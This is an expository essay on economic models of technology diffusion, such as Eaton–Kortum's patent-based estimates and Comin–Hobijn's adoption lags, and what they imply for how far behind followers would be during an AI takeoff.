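# Technology diffusion models from growth economics and AI takeoff forecasts

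## Leaders, followers and ways to measure a lead

Technology diffusion is the spread of an invention from its place of origin to the other firms and countries that could use it. Growth economists study it because a new method raises output only where people use it, and countries differ greatly in how soon they adopt it. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries adopted the fifteen technologies they studied an average of 45 years after invention. The figures people quote for artificial intelligence (AI) are in months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

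The 45 years run from an invention to its first use in a given country, whereas the four months are the time since the best closed model was only as capable as today's best open one. This difference in definition must explain some of the gap between the two figures. But the ratio is well over a hundred to one, so it matters a good deal for AI forecasts which figure, if either, is right to use.

### Why a takeoff forecast needs a follower

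Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human experts. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, starts takeoff with an AI that fully automates coding and ends it with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its worked example puts a year and a half between the two. Takeoff could be this fast because better models can do more of the research that leads to the next models.

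Much of that research's output is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield the same AI capability from less computing, or more capability from the same computing. If a new training method halves the computing that a given model needs, a developer who learns the method gains as much for that model as one who doubles its stock of chips. Unlike chips, the method can reach a rival through a published paper or an engineer who changes jobs.

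A takeoff model with only one developer can forecast a date for each milestone, but not who else will be close behind when it arrives. The frontier is the best capability that anyone has reached at a given date, the leader is the developer or country that holds it, and a follower is one that is trying to catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for the leader "to achieve complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, contrasts two views of that prospect. On the first, AI is like earlier technologies in that rivals imitate and invest, early leads wear away, and the only real uncertainty is how quickly. On the second, a leader's AI may speed up the leader's own research, or bring in money for more hardware, and so widen the lead faster than imitation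 can narrow it.

Both sides can accept that discoveries reach rivals. They disagree about how quickly a lead compounds and how quickly the leader's discoveries spread. If a takeoff lasted eighteen months and discoveries took decades to spread, every other developer would still be waiting when it ended, whereas with a lag of four months, a rival would begin its own takeoff before the leader was a quarter of the way through. This assumes that the lag would stay at four months, but faster progress at the frontier might well change it.

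The same quantity matters to a government that restrains its own developers, which wants to know how long they would stay ahead of a foreign rival that does not stop. Because of diffusion, when a leader slows down, its follower slows somewhat too, and the AI Futures Project counts this in favour of restraint. If American companies advance more slowly, Chinese companies have worse algorithms to steal and less capable models to distil, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs.

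### Why ideas can spread, and why they may do so slowly

Economists call ideas non-rival because one party's use of an idea does not prevent another's. Any number of firms can use the same algorithm at once, including the firm that discovered it, whereas two firms cannot both use a chip's full capacity at the same time. A follower therefore need not repeat all of the leader's work, and its costs can be lower than the leader's were.

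Google developed the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used the design to overtake Google. A commentary in Lawfare concludes more generally that knowledge is "leaky", and that a leader that speeds up often helps its competitors catch up faster. The case shows that a follower can pass a leader by using the leader's own idea, but it is weaker evidence about how fast ideas leak when their owner wants to keep them secret, because Google chose to publish the design.

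Followers may be unable to use an idea right away even if it is non-rival, meaning that anyone could use it without loss to its discoverer. The idea may be secret. A follower that obtains the description may lack people who understand it, or the description may omit the tricks that made the method work. Many ideas are also useless without equipment, which is rival. A government with complete drawings of a power station still has to raise the money and build the station, and it may sensibly wait years before doing so.

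AI also has rival inputs. The AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* puts China only three to six months behind the United States even if America has five times the computing power. Part of the reason it gives is that many companies and uses share each country's chips, so the lead depends on how much computing power a single project can concentrate. If that is right, the lag between two developers does not by itself show how fast ideas travel. A follower may be six months behind because it learned of the leader's methods late, or because it learned of them immediately but had too few chips to use them.

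### Three measures of being behind

A follower's distance behind a leader can be measured in three ways. The capability gap is the difference between them in units of capability or productivity. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a negotiated pause in AI development, distinguishes the three, which avoids a good deal of confusion.

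The calendar lag is the most familiar of these measures, and economists used it long before it was applied to AI. For ten major technologies and 185 countries, Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Emilie Rovito calculated how many years earlier the United States had reached each country's intensity of use. The blog post *Technology Lags* (2009) reproduces their summary of the method. Epoch AI reports both the calendar lag and the capability gap for AI models. The four-month lag quoted above corresponded to an average gap of 8 points on its index of benchmark performance.

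To get from one to the other one needs the speed of the frontier. Suppose that capability grows at a steady exponential rate *g*, and that the follower stands where the leader stood *L* months ago. Then the gap in natural logarithms is

gap = *g* × *L*.

Logarithms are convenient here because the difference between the logarithms of two quantities corresponds to the ratio between the quantities. If the frontier doubles every six months, a follower with a six-month lag is one doubling behind, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. If the frontier instead doubles every month and a half, the same lag contains four doublings, and the leader is ahead by a factor of 16. If algorithmic efficiency is what doubles, the follower needs twice the leader's computing power to match its results in the first case and 16 times as much in the second.

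Conversely, a follower that stays behind by a constant factor of 2 has a calendar lag of six months in the slow case and six weeks in the fast one. A shrinking lag therefore does not by itself show that the follower is catching up, because the frontier may have sped up while the factor stayed the same.

Growth would not be steady during a takeoff, so measuring a lead would require following the frontier's actual path. In Gan's scenario, where a full-speed takeoff lasts eighteen months, the leader covers the second half of the capability scale in about the last three months. A rival three months behind at the finish would be only halfway up the scale. The scale is a construct of the model, and half of it need not correspond to half of anything that matters in a laboratory or a war. Still, the scenario shows why a lag of a few months may not be small.

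### How a gap closes

The simplest account of catching up is that the follower acquires a fixed share of what it still lacks in each period. That share is the diffusion rate, here written δ. It makes sense if the flow of useful ideas depends on how many the follower has yet to receive: far behind the leader there is plenty to copy, and close behind there is little. If the leader stands still and the follower has no other source of progress, a gap that starts at *G*₀ shrinks exponentially,

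*G*(*t*) = *G*₀*e*^(−δ*t*),

and it falls by half every ln 2/δ units of time, or roughly 0.69 divided by the rate. This is the half-life of the gap. Closing nine-tenths of it takes about 3.3 half-lives.

Rates that look similar can differ greatly if their units differ. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology had converged at an average of 4 percent a year. Sytsma gives 0.14 a year as an illustrative rate for the gap in technology quality between two economic blocs. In Gan's model, the follower receives 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. The half-lives in the first and last rows below are calculated from the rates.

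| Source | Gap that closes | Rate | Half-life | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and colleagues | Countries' use of a typical technology | 4% a year | About 17 years | Historical data |
| Sytsma | Technology quality between two blocs | 14% a year | About 5 years | Illustration |
| Gan | AI capability, through diffusion alone | 10.6% a month | About 6.5 months | Fitted to an assumed scenario |

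Only the historical rate is based on measurement. Gan chose the monthly figure so that the model would reproduce a lag and a catch-up time that the AI Futures Project had proposed, so it reflects those forecasters' judgement. The table is therefore not evidence that AI ideas spread thirty times faster than older technologies.

A gap does not have to close. In Sytsma's model, the quality gap decays as above if the coefficient that governs it is negative, and grows exponentially if the coefficient is positive. The positive case represents an intelligence explosion, where the leader uses its better AI to build better AI still. Much of the dispute over decisive advantage is about the sign of this coefficient, although Sytsma also finds that a lead can grow when the coefficient is negative, if wide use of AI generates enough learning and the learning leads to wider use.

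### Why catching up can take longer than the lag

When diffusion closes the gap exponentially, a follower that relies on diffusion alone never fully catches up, even with a leader that has stopped advancing. It halves the gap, then halves what remains, and so on. To catch up, the follower also needs its own research, and the time it takes depends on how its progress divides between diffusion and research.

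In the earlier example, the frontier doubles every six months and the follower stays six months behind. If the follower does all its own research at a constant speed, it catches up six months after the leader stops, so catch-up time equals calendar lag. Now suppose four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. Until the leader stops, an observer would see no difference, because the gap and the lag are the same in both cases. After that, the follower gradually runs out of new ideas to copy. It closes a little over two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six months to close the rest.

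The general formula, which Gan derives for constant research speed, is

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/δ,

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. In the example *u* is 4. Diffusion was closing four-fifths of one-sixth of the gap each month, so δ is about 0.133, and the formula gives twelve months. The more a follower depends on the leader, the longer its catch-up time exceeds its lag. An observer who knows only that a rival is six months behind therefore does not know how long the leader could safely pause.

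One of the three measures can rise while another falls and the third stays the same. In Gan's scenario, two countries agree to stop advancing their AI when the follower is six months behind and twelve months from catching up. After a year in which both comply, the capability gap is unchanged. The calendar lag has grown from six months to eighteen, because the follower is still at the level the leader reached eighteen months earlier. The catch-up time has fallen from twelve months to 8.6, because both countries kept installing chips during the pause, and a follower that broke the agreement would have more computing power for research than it had at the start.

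## How ideas cross borders in the Eaton–Kortum model

Nobody records ideas crossing borders, so economists have to infer diffusion rates from other data. Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum used patents. In *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion* (1994), they modelled a world in which research in one country raises productivity in the others after a delay, then found the delays that best matched data from Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States. Unlike Sytsma's and Gan's, the resulting diffusion rates come from data, though they also depend a good deal on the model's assumptions.

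Eaton and Kortum's 2002 trade model is a separate model in which countries benefit from foreign technology by importing goods made with it. Keller (2004) points out in *International Technology Diffusion* that importing has no effect on innovation in this model.

### From an idea to higher productivity

Ideas come from research. If country *i* has a workforce *W*ᵢ and a share *s*ᵢ of it does research, the number of new ideas per year is

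*R*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ *s*ᵢ^β *W*ᵢ.

Here *a*ᵢ is the productivity of research, and β, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how research talent varies. If everyone is equally good at research, β is 1 and doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas. If only a few people are good at it, β is close to 0 and hiring more researchers produces few extra ideas.

Each idea improves one of *J* inputs to production, and chance determines both which input it improves and how good the idea is. The probability that an idea's quality exceeds *q* is *q*^(−θ), for any *q* of at least 1. At the value of θ that Eaton and Kortum eventually chose, 1.6, a third of ideas have a quality above 2 and one in forty has a quality above 10.

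Chance also determines how long an idea takes to reach each country. Of the ideas from country *i* that have not yet reached country *n*, a fraction εₙᵢ arrives each year. The probability that an idea has arrived within *x* years of its invention is

1 − *e*^(−εₙᵢ*x*),

and the mean delay is 1/εₙᵢ. A rate of 0.02 a year means a mean delay of 50 years, but individual delays vary widely: about 18 percent of ideas arrive within ten years, and 14 percent take more than a century. Every pair of countries has its own rate in each direction. So does each country's use of its own inventions, since even a domestic idea takes time to reach the factory.

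Let *B*ₙᵢ be the backlog of ideas that country *i* has invented and country *n* has not yet received. New ideas add to it and arrivals reduce it:

d*B*ₙᵢ/d*t* = *R*ᵢ − εₙᵢ*B*ₙᵢ.

Firms do not use every idea that arrives. They adopt one only if it is better than the technique they already use for the same input, and an idea that has spent thirty years in the backlog may no longer be. Let μₙ be the number of ideas per input that have arrived in country *n* so far, whether or not anyone used them. It grows by

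dμₙ/d*t* = (1/*J*) Σᵢ εₙᵢ*B*ₙᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the countries that invent things, including *n* itself. A new arrival has a chance of about 1/μₙ of beating all its predecessors, just as the last of twenty random draws has one chance in twenty of being the highest. Productivity, *A*ₙ, is the geometric mean of the qualities in use, and it is proportional to μₙ^(1/θ).

### Why growth rates converge while levels differ

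If research productivity were constant, growth would peter out, because improvements become rarer as ideas accumulate. Eaton and Kortum assume instead that research productivity rises in proportion to the ideas a country has already received, so that *a*ᵢ = αμᵢ, with the same α everywhere. In a steady state, where productivity in every country grows at a constant rate *g*, each μ grows at θ*g*, and the equations above combine into

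θ*g* = (α/*J*) Σᵢ [εₙᵢ/(εₙᵢ + θ*g*)] × (μᵢ/μₙ) × *s*ᵢ^β *W*ᵢ.

The fraction in square brackets is the number of country *i*'s ideas that reach country *n* in a year, divided by the number that country *i* invents in that year. It is close to 1 if ideas travel quickly and close to 0 if they travel slowly.

If country *n* falls further behind the others, μₙ shrinks relative to each μᵢ, so every foreign term on the right gets larger. Country *n* then grows faster because more of the foreign ideas it receives are better than what it has. A country that pulls ahead finds fewer such ideas and slows down. The adjustment ends when all countries grow at the same rate, though their productivity levels can still differ. A country that adopts ideas slowly can match the common growth rate only with a lower μₙ, so its productivity stays permanently lower.

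This fits Eaton's (1999) finding in *Technology and the Global Economy* that the rich countries grew at very similar rates over two decades and kept fairly stable relative positions. The extreme cases fit less well. Eaton and Kortum (1995) point out in *Engines of Growth* that if ideas spread equally fast within and between all countries, a country's productivity should not depend on how much research it does, yet countries that spend more on research are more productive. If no ideas crossed borders, productivity levels would drift apart, and inventors would have no reason to patent abroad.

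A simple case shows how the diffusion rate relates to the calendar lag. Suppose that one country does all the research and adopts its own ideas immediately, while a follower receives them at rate ε. The formula then gives μ in the follower as a fraction ε/(ε + θ*g*) of μ in the leader, and it follows that

calendar lag = ln(1 + θ*g*/ε)/(θ*g*).

If θ is 1.6 and the leader's productivity grows 3.6 percent a year, a follower that receives ideas after a mean delay of ten years has 75 percent of the leader's productivity, which puts it about 8 years behind. With a mean delay of fifty years, it has 43 percent and is about 24 years behind. The follower's productivity also grows 3.6 percent a year in both cases.

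The follower's lag is shorter than the mean delay because some ideas arrive early, and those that arrive last are mostly obsolete by then. Treating an Eaton–Kortum delay as a calendar lag would therefore overstate how far behind the follower is, and the error would be larger with a longer delay or a faster-advancing frontier.

In the Eaton–Kortum model, countries can grow at the same rate even when ideas spread between them very slowly. In one experiment, Eaton and Kortum cut the diffusion rate between the United States and the other four countries to 0.0001 a year, a mean delay of 10,000 years. In the new steady state, the United States still grew as fast as the others, but with less than a tenth of their productivity. Growth rates equalize only in the very long run, and a takeoff lasting a year or two would end long before much of that adjustment had happened.

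Away from the steady state, countries' growth rates can differ for decades. Between 1950 and 1990, manufacturing productivity grew by 7.4 percent a year in Japan and 2.6 percent in the United States. In *Engines of Growth*, Eaton and Kortum used the diffusion rates from their earlier paper to simulate these forty years. They reproduced Japan's rapid growth, and the later slowdown in Japan, Germany and France, by assuming that these countries had a large backlog of foreign ideas in 1950 and gradually used it up. This is plausible, but they had no measure of the backlogs and chose their overall size to fit the data. The simulation also did not reproduce the British revival of the 1980s.

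### What a foreign patent tells an economist

An inventor has to apply for a patent in each country where they want legal protection. Applying costs money, and most inventors apply in only one country. A French inventor who applies in Japan presumably thinks somebody may use the invention there. But there may be many French patents in Japan because France has a lot of ideas or because Japan is a large market, so the number of patents alone doesn't show how quickly French ideas reach Japan. Eaton and Kortum therefore modelled the inventor's decision about where to patent.

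The owner of an idea earns money in a country only after firms there have adopted it, and only until somebody copies it or invents something better. The expected value of the idea is

*V* = ∫₀^∞ π *e*^(−(*r*+ι)*x*) (1 − *e*^(−ε*x*)) *S*(*x*) d*x*,

where *x* is the time since the invention, π is the yearly profit once the idea is in use, and *r* is the interest rate, which Eaton and Kortum set at 7 percent. The imitation rate ι is the chance per year that the owner loses the idea to a copier. The term in brackets is the probability that the idea has arrived, and *S*(*x*) is the probability that nothing better has replaced it. The profit is larger in a larger economy, and larger if the idea is much better than what firms used before.

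A patent lowers ι. The inventor applies if this raises *V* by more than the cost of applying, so only ideas above a certain quality are worth patenting. That threshold is higher where patents are expensive or the market is small. It is also higher where ideas arrive slowly, because a patent protects no income until somebody uses the idea.

Most of the other influences are measurable. Eaton and Kortum had the number of research staff in each country, the size of each economy, and a survey of patent costs, which ranged from about $1,000 in France to nearly $4,800 for most foreigners applying in Japan. If American inventors file fewer patents in a country than these figures imply, slow diffusion is a possible explanation. Productivity is a further check, because if a country really receives many ideas quickly, it should be productive.

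### The five-country estimates

Inventors strongly favoured their home country when applying for patents in 1988. American inventors filed about 75,600 applications in the United States, 16,300 in Germany and 15,400 in Japan. The model had to match 35 figures for the five countries, consisting of 25 patent counts and each country's productivity and research employment.

Five countries have 25 diffusion rates, counting each country's use of its own ideas. That is too many to estimate separately, so Eaton and Kortum made each rate the product of a speed for the country of origin and a speed for the country of destination, multiplied by 9.77 if the two countries are the same. For example, Japan's speed as an origin is 0.020 a year and the speed of the United States as a destination is fixed at 1, so Japanese ideas reached the United States at a rate of 0.020 a year, a mean delay of 50 years.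 Within Japan the rate was 0.17, a mean delay of about 6 years. Here are all 25 mean delays in years, calculated from the fitted speeds and rounded to two figures.

| Origin of idea | To Germany | To France | To UK | To Japan | To US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.6 | 20 | 47 | 31 | 27 |
| France | 78 | 10 | 240 | 160 | 140 |
| UK | 18 | 23 | 5.6 | 36 | 31 |
| Japan | 29 | 37 | 88 | 5.9 | 50 |
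| US | 190 | 250 | 580 | 380 | 34 |

Eaton and Kortum's estimate that the average American idea takes nearly six centuries to reach Britain is hard to believe. They acknowledge that the delays are large, but call them consistent with studies of individual products. However, as they say in a footnote, those studies measured how fast a product's market reaches its full size, whereas their rate is the chance that a country starts using an idea at all.

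I think the American row has more to do with how the model counts ideas than with how ideas travel.

The fitted value of β is only 0.012, so the number of ideas depends almost entirely on the size of the workforce. The United States had 120 million workers to Germany's 29 million, so in the model it gets about four times as many ideas for any given level of technology. If those ideas had spread as fast as German ones, the American lead in productivity would have been much larger than it was. The discrepancy disappears if American ideas spread very slowly.

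The same β limits how useful the fitted model is for forecasting a takeoff. When Eaton and Kortum removed all patent protection from the model, the number of researchers in the five countries fell by more than four-fifths, yet productivity growth fell only from 3.56 to 3.52 percent a year. In a takeoff, AI multiplies the amount of research. If that worked like hiring more researchers, it would barely raise productivity growth in a model with these parameters.

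Many ideas can cross borders each year even if they take decades on average to arrive. American ideas became usable at home after a mean of 34 years, and Japanese ideas became usable in the United States after a mean of 50. By the steady-state formula, the number of American ideas that became usable in the United States in a given year equaled 34 percent of the number of American inventions made that year. The equivalent figure for Japanese ideas was 26 percent of Japanese inventions. The paper attributes 42 percent of American productivity growth to foreign research, including 19 percentage points from Japan and 14 from Germany. The abstract rounds the 42 percent up to about half.

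American inventors nevertheless earned 98 percent of their revenue at home. The fitted imitation rates explain why. A patent at home prevented copying almost completely, whereas a patent abroad lowered the imitation rate only from 22.6 to 22.1 percent a year. At that rate, somebody copies an idea after four or five years on average, usually long before a foreign country adopts it. Only about 1 percent of American ideas would reach Japan before being copied. The foreign country still becomes more productive when it adopts a copied idea, but the inventor earns almost nothing from it there.

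The model fits productivity and research employment well, but it poorly fits the patent data used to estimate the flows of ideas. For instance, it predicts 12,000 patent applications by Japanese inventors in the United States, when they filed about 30,000. Eaton and Kortum urge caution because they had little data from few countries.

Their revision supports this. In the 1994 version, American and Japanese research together accounted for between 41 and 47 percent of growth in the three European countries. The published version, *International technology diffusion* (Eaton and Kortum, 1999), put the share at two-thirds or more in all five countries. It also found foreign research to be about two-thirds as potent as domestic research. Both versions support the broad conclusion that large countries get much of their growth from foreign ideas, but the delays for particular pairs of countries deserve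 little trust.

Keller objects more generally that the model assumes particular probability distributions for the quality of ideas and for their delays, which are very difficult to test within the model. He also cites Giovanni Peri, who estimated technology flows in a similar model without imposing all its equilibrium conditions and found that the resulting stocks of technology had no significant effect on productivity. If Peri is right, the Eaton–Kortum model's assumptions may be producing some of its results.

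### Ideas that nobody patents

When an idea is not patented, patent counts cannot show whether it takes weeks or centuries to cross a border. Suppose that an AI laboratory keeps a training method secret. An engineer might take it to a foreign rival a month later, or it might never get out. If the laboratory instead publishes the method without seeking a patent, rivals everywhere may use it within weeks. None of these cases produces a patent application.

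The relative sizes of patent counts would still be informative if inventors everywhere kept the same share of their ideas secret and secret ideas spread as fast as patented ones, because all counts would fall in proportion. But inventors presumably choose secrecy because they expect it to slow the spread of an idea, a connection Eaton and Kortum exclude by assuming that patenting does not affect diffusion. If one country's inventors relied on secrecy more than others, they would file few patents anywhere, and an economist who fitted the model could mistake this for slow diffusion.

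Without the 25 patent counts, Eaton and Kortum would have had only ten figures, too few to determine 17 parameters. Similarly, an AI researcher who knew only each laboratory's staff numbers and model performance could not tell whether a follower that performs well had copied quickly or discovered a lot for itself.

The problem also exists outside AI. Keller notes that firms leave a large share of their innovations unpatented. Patents also omit tacit knowledge, the part of a technique that its practitioners cannot fully write down and usually pass on in person.

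### What later models changed

Eaton and Kortum (1996), in *Trade in Ideas*, extended the approach to more members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They found that innovation in the United States, Germany and Japan produced more than half of the growth in every country they studied. In the 1995 working-paper version, they reported that all the countries except the United States got almost all their productivity growth from abroad. A typical rich country thus depends on foreign ideas much more than the American figure of 42 percent suggests.

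All these models treat an economy as a single sector. *Knowledge Diffusion and Trade Across Countries and Sectors* (Cai, Li and Santacreu, 2016) keeps the exponentially distributed delays but lets ideas spread between industries as well as countries, and lets trade and the spread of knowledge operate separately. It uses patent citations, the references in a patent to earlier patents, to measure which industries use which knowledge. A citation is more direct evidence that somebody used an idea than a foreign patent application is, but citations still miss ideas kept secret, because both inventors must have patented.

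Trade affects research differently when a model has several sectors. In a model with one sector, lower trade costs give innovators a larger market but also more competition, and the two effects on research cancel out. With many sectors, countries move research towards the industries where they have a comparative advantage. Cai and colleagues (2022) found in *Knowledge Diffusion, Trade, and Innovation across Countries and Sectors* that differences in how knowledge spreads strengthen this specialisation.

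Buera and Oberfield (2020), in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, tie diffusion more closely to trade. In their model, the growth of a country's stock of knowledge depends only on its trade shares and its trading partners' stocks of knowledge, so economists can use plentiful trade statistics in place of patents. This requires assuming that knowledge follows trade, which Eaton had doubted based on his work with Kortum. The two had found trade barriers too high for goods to be the main carrier of new technology, except to some small countries close to its source, and concluded that the benefits of innovation spread mostly as ideas.

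Another way to trace ideas without patent data is to look at how similar countries' products become. Ramondo and Lind, in *Global Innovation and Knowledge Diffusion*, reason that a country's own innovations make its goods distinctive, while shared ideas make countries' goods easier to substitute for one another. The way buyers switch between countries' goods can therefore reveal which countries share ideas. Of the approaches here, this one is the easiest to imagine using for secretive AI developers, since their customers' choices are observable even if their methods are not. But two laboratories can also build similar products because they made the same discovery independently.

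## Adoption lags in the Comin–Hobijn studies

Comin and Hobijn started from what countries actually used, such as steamship tonnage, numbers of cars and kilowatt-hours of electricity. Their data covered fifteen technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. A patent application, by contrast, shows only that an inventor expected somebody to use an idea. In 2010 they published an average adoption lag of 45 years. Their 2008 working paper, the source of the detailed results below, has 47.

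Comin and Hobijn inferred when each technology arrived in a country from how its use grew afterwards, not from records of the first steamship or telephone there. Both figures therefore depend on a model of how use of a newly arrived technology grows.

### Reading a date from a curve

In the model, a technology such as the steamship comes as a series of vintages, each slightly better than the last, and a firm can get a new vintage only by acquiring new equipment. Before anyone in a country can use a vintage, a supplier must pay a fixed cost to introduce it there, and vintages closer to the frontier cost more to introduce. Suppliers therefore wait until a vintage is *D* years old, where *D* is the country's adoption lag. Higher barriers to adoption make *D* longer. Market size does not affect *D*, because Comin and Hobijn assume that a larger market raises the cost of introducing a vintage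 as much as it raises the profit.

A country that adopts a technology at date *T* has *t* − *T* years' worth of vintages by date *t*, and a wider range of vintages makes its firms more productive. The second year's vintages double the range, but the fiftieth year's add only 2 percent. Use of the technology therefore grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a recent adopter is still on the steep part of the curve when an early adopter has reached the flat part.

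The equation that Comin and Hobijn fitted is

*m* = β₁ + *y* + β₂*t* + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(*t* − *T*) − (1 − α)(*y* − *l*)],

plus an error term. Here *m* is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, *y* is the logarithm of gross domestic product (GDP), and *y* − *l* is the logarithm of GDP per person. They set α, capital's share of income, at 0.3. They set μ, which governs the gain from variety, at 1.3, so that a country with ten times the range of vintages is about twice as productive with the technology. The constant β₁ differs between countries and absorbs how heavily each one uses the technology. This leaves the bend in the curve as the only evidence about *T*.

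*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) illustrates the idea with telephone lines. Countries' curves have roughly the same shape, but a late arrival shifts a curve to the right and low usage intensity shifts it down.

Comin and Hobijn estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813 and Argentina in 1868. After allowing for income and the common trend, the remaining term in their equation is *k* ln(*t* − *T*), where *k* is β₃(μ − 1) and *T* is the adoption year. This term grows at a rate of *k*/(*t* − *T*). In 1900 the two countries were 87 and 32 years past adoption, so the term was growing 2.7 times as fast in Argentina. By 1950 it was growing only 1.7 times as fast.

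An economist has to infer the date from the growth rate. Suppose that *k* is 0.8, an invented figure, and that this part of Argentine tonnage was growing 2.5 percent a year in 1900. Then *t* − *T* is 0.8/0.025, or 32 years, so *T* is 1868. In practice, Comin and Hobijn fitted the whole curve at once. They first estimated all the parameters for the United States, whose data they trusted most, and then used the American values of β₂ and β₃ for every other country.

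The amount of shipping does not affect the estimated adoption date. Japan had more tonnage than Argentina, but its estimated date is later, 1901, because its curve was steeper. That date is somewhat doubtful, since the equation explains only 14 percent of the variation in Japanese tonnage. The model cannot account for the loss of almost the entire Japanese merchant fleet in the Second World War.

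Dates are also much harder to recover from the flat part of a curve. In the example above, underestimating Argentine growth in 1900 by 0.2 percentage points would move the arrival date back by three years. The same error in 1980 would move it back by 44 years.

### The estimated lags

Comin and Hobijn had more than ten annual observations for 1,278 country-technology pairs. In nearly a third of these, the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the technology's invention. They discarded those estimates and a few very imprecise ones, which left 836. The table gives average lags in years for some of the older technologies. The last three columns are each technology's average plus Comin and Hobijn's regional deviations.

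| Technology | Invention | All countries | United States | Other OECD, without Britain and Japan | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 | 68 | 142 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | 57 | 74 | 121 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 56 | 35 | 34 | 87 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 | 26 | 68 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 | 32 | 69 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 | 33 | 48 |
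| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 34 | 26 | 29 | 55 |

The African figures for ships, the telegraph and aviation rest on only two or three countries each.

Adoption lags vary so much that the overall average is a poor guide to any particular case. The median lag is 35 years, and the standard deviation is 39. Differences between technologies account for 54 percent of the variance, differences between countries for 18 percent, and the two jointly for 11 percent. The remaining 17 percent is unexplained. The technology is therefore a better predictor of the lag than the country.

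The average adoption lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, and the trend was about the same before and after 1950. Comin and Hobijn conclude that adoption was accelerating long before computers or post-war globalization. They also note that the trend cannot continue forever. The average lag for the internet, which they date from 1983, was only eight years, so a straight line would reach zero for technologies invented soon after 2000.

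How quickly a country adopts technology relative to others can also change. For technologies invented before 1950, Hong Kong, Korea, Taiwan and Singapore often had longer lags than sub-Saharan Africa, but they adopted later inventions about as fast as the OECD countries did. Latin America went from adopting faster than average to adopting slower than average. In the 2006 version of their study, which covered only 21 countries, Comin and Hobijn attributed adoption lags largely to low education and a lack of openness to trade.

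Comin and Hobijn calculated how rich each country would be if it differed from the United States only in its adoption lag. American productivity grew 1.4 percent a year, so in the model each extra year of lag lowers income per person by 2 percent. A country 25 years behind would be about 40 percent poorer. They compared these predictions with actual incomes in 123 countries and found that adoption lags account for at least a quarter of the income differences between countries. Among rich countries, the predicted differences were about as large as the actual ones.

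This accounting exercise attributes a quarter of income differences to adoption lags, but it does not establish causation. Poverty could also delay adoption, in which case the lags would cause less than a quarter of the differences.

### How much to trust the average

Lags are measured from invention, so even the leading country has one. Across the fifteen technologies, the average lag for the United States was about 21 years, so the average country adopted some 25 years after the United States. Forecasters who need the gap between a follower and the leader should therefore start from 25 years, not the 45 years measured from invention, if they use these estimates at all.

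The starting dates also mark different kinds of events. Comin and Hobijn date steamships from the first American patent for a steamboat design, but railways from the first regular service for goods and passengers. The 25-year American lag for steamships therefore includes the time taken to turn a patented design into a useful ship, while the lag for railways excludes that stage.

Some of the estimated dates are clearly not dates of first use. The British figures for passenger railways imply adoption in about 1931, more than a century after the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in England. Passenger railways are among the technologies that the equation fits worst. For a third of the countries, it predicts use less accurately than the country's own average would. Comin and Hobijn attribute this to the decline of American rail travel late in the period, which produced a trend that does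 not fit countries without such a decline.

Most of the other estimates fit much better. The equation does worse than a simple average in only 6.8 percent of all cases, and in the rest it explains 81 percent of the variation on average. Comin and Hobijn also tested their procedure on artificial data generated from the model and recovered the true lags to within about two weeks. This shows that the procedure works when the model is correct, but not that the model describes British trains correctly.

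Discarding implausible estimates probably biases the average lag upwards. Comin and Hobijn removed an estimate if it put adoption far too early, but had no equivalent test for one that put adoption far too late. Some of the lags they kept are still negative. The first-percentile estimate for the telephone puts adoption seven years before Bell invented it. But many of the missing estimates are for old technologies in poor countries, which tended to adopt them slowly. Comin and Hobijn think this makes their estimated lags for poor countries too short.

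The choice of technologies matters more. Without ships and railways, the average lag falls from 47 years to about 35. All fifteen technologies also became important enough for governments or industries to count them. Most consist of expensive equipment or depend on it, and none resembles a method that a firm can read about and try the same week.

The average also weights all countries equally, so a country of two million people counts as much as China. But only a handful of countries matter to most questions about who might catch up with a technological leader. In the table, the rich countries grouped as "other OECD" were usually zero to 25 years behind the United States, with ships the main exception.

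Part of the fall in lags for newer inventions arises because the data end in 2003. A country needed more than ten annual observations to be included, so it had to have adopted a technology by the early 1990s. This limits the measurable lag to about twenty years for mobile phones and ten for the internet, and the longest estimated lags are very close to those limits. Excluding later adopters makes the new technologies seem to have spread faster. But the cutoff cannot explain the whole trend, because lags also fell between steamships and aircraft, for which the limits were far above the average lags.

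In the World Intellectual Property Organization working paper *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimated a similar model with 31 technologies and 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years, so the original figure does not depend entirely on the fifteen technologies used, though it may still depend on the method, which is much the same. They also found that lags fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000, but nobody could yet have observed a fifty-year lag for a technology invented since 2000.

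### Usage lags

A simpler measure, the calendar lag, needs neither the model nor the invention date. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) applied it to countries' use of technology in *World Technology Usage Lags* and called the result a usage lag. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

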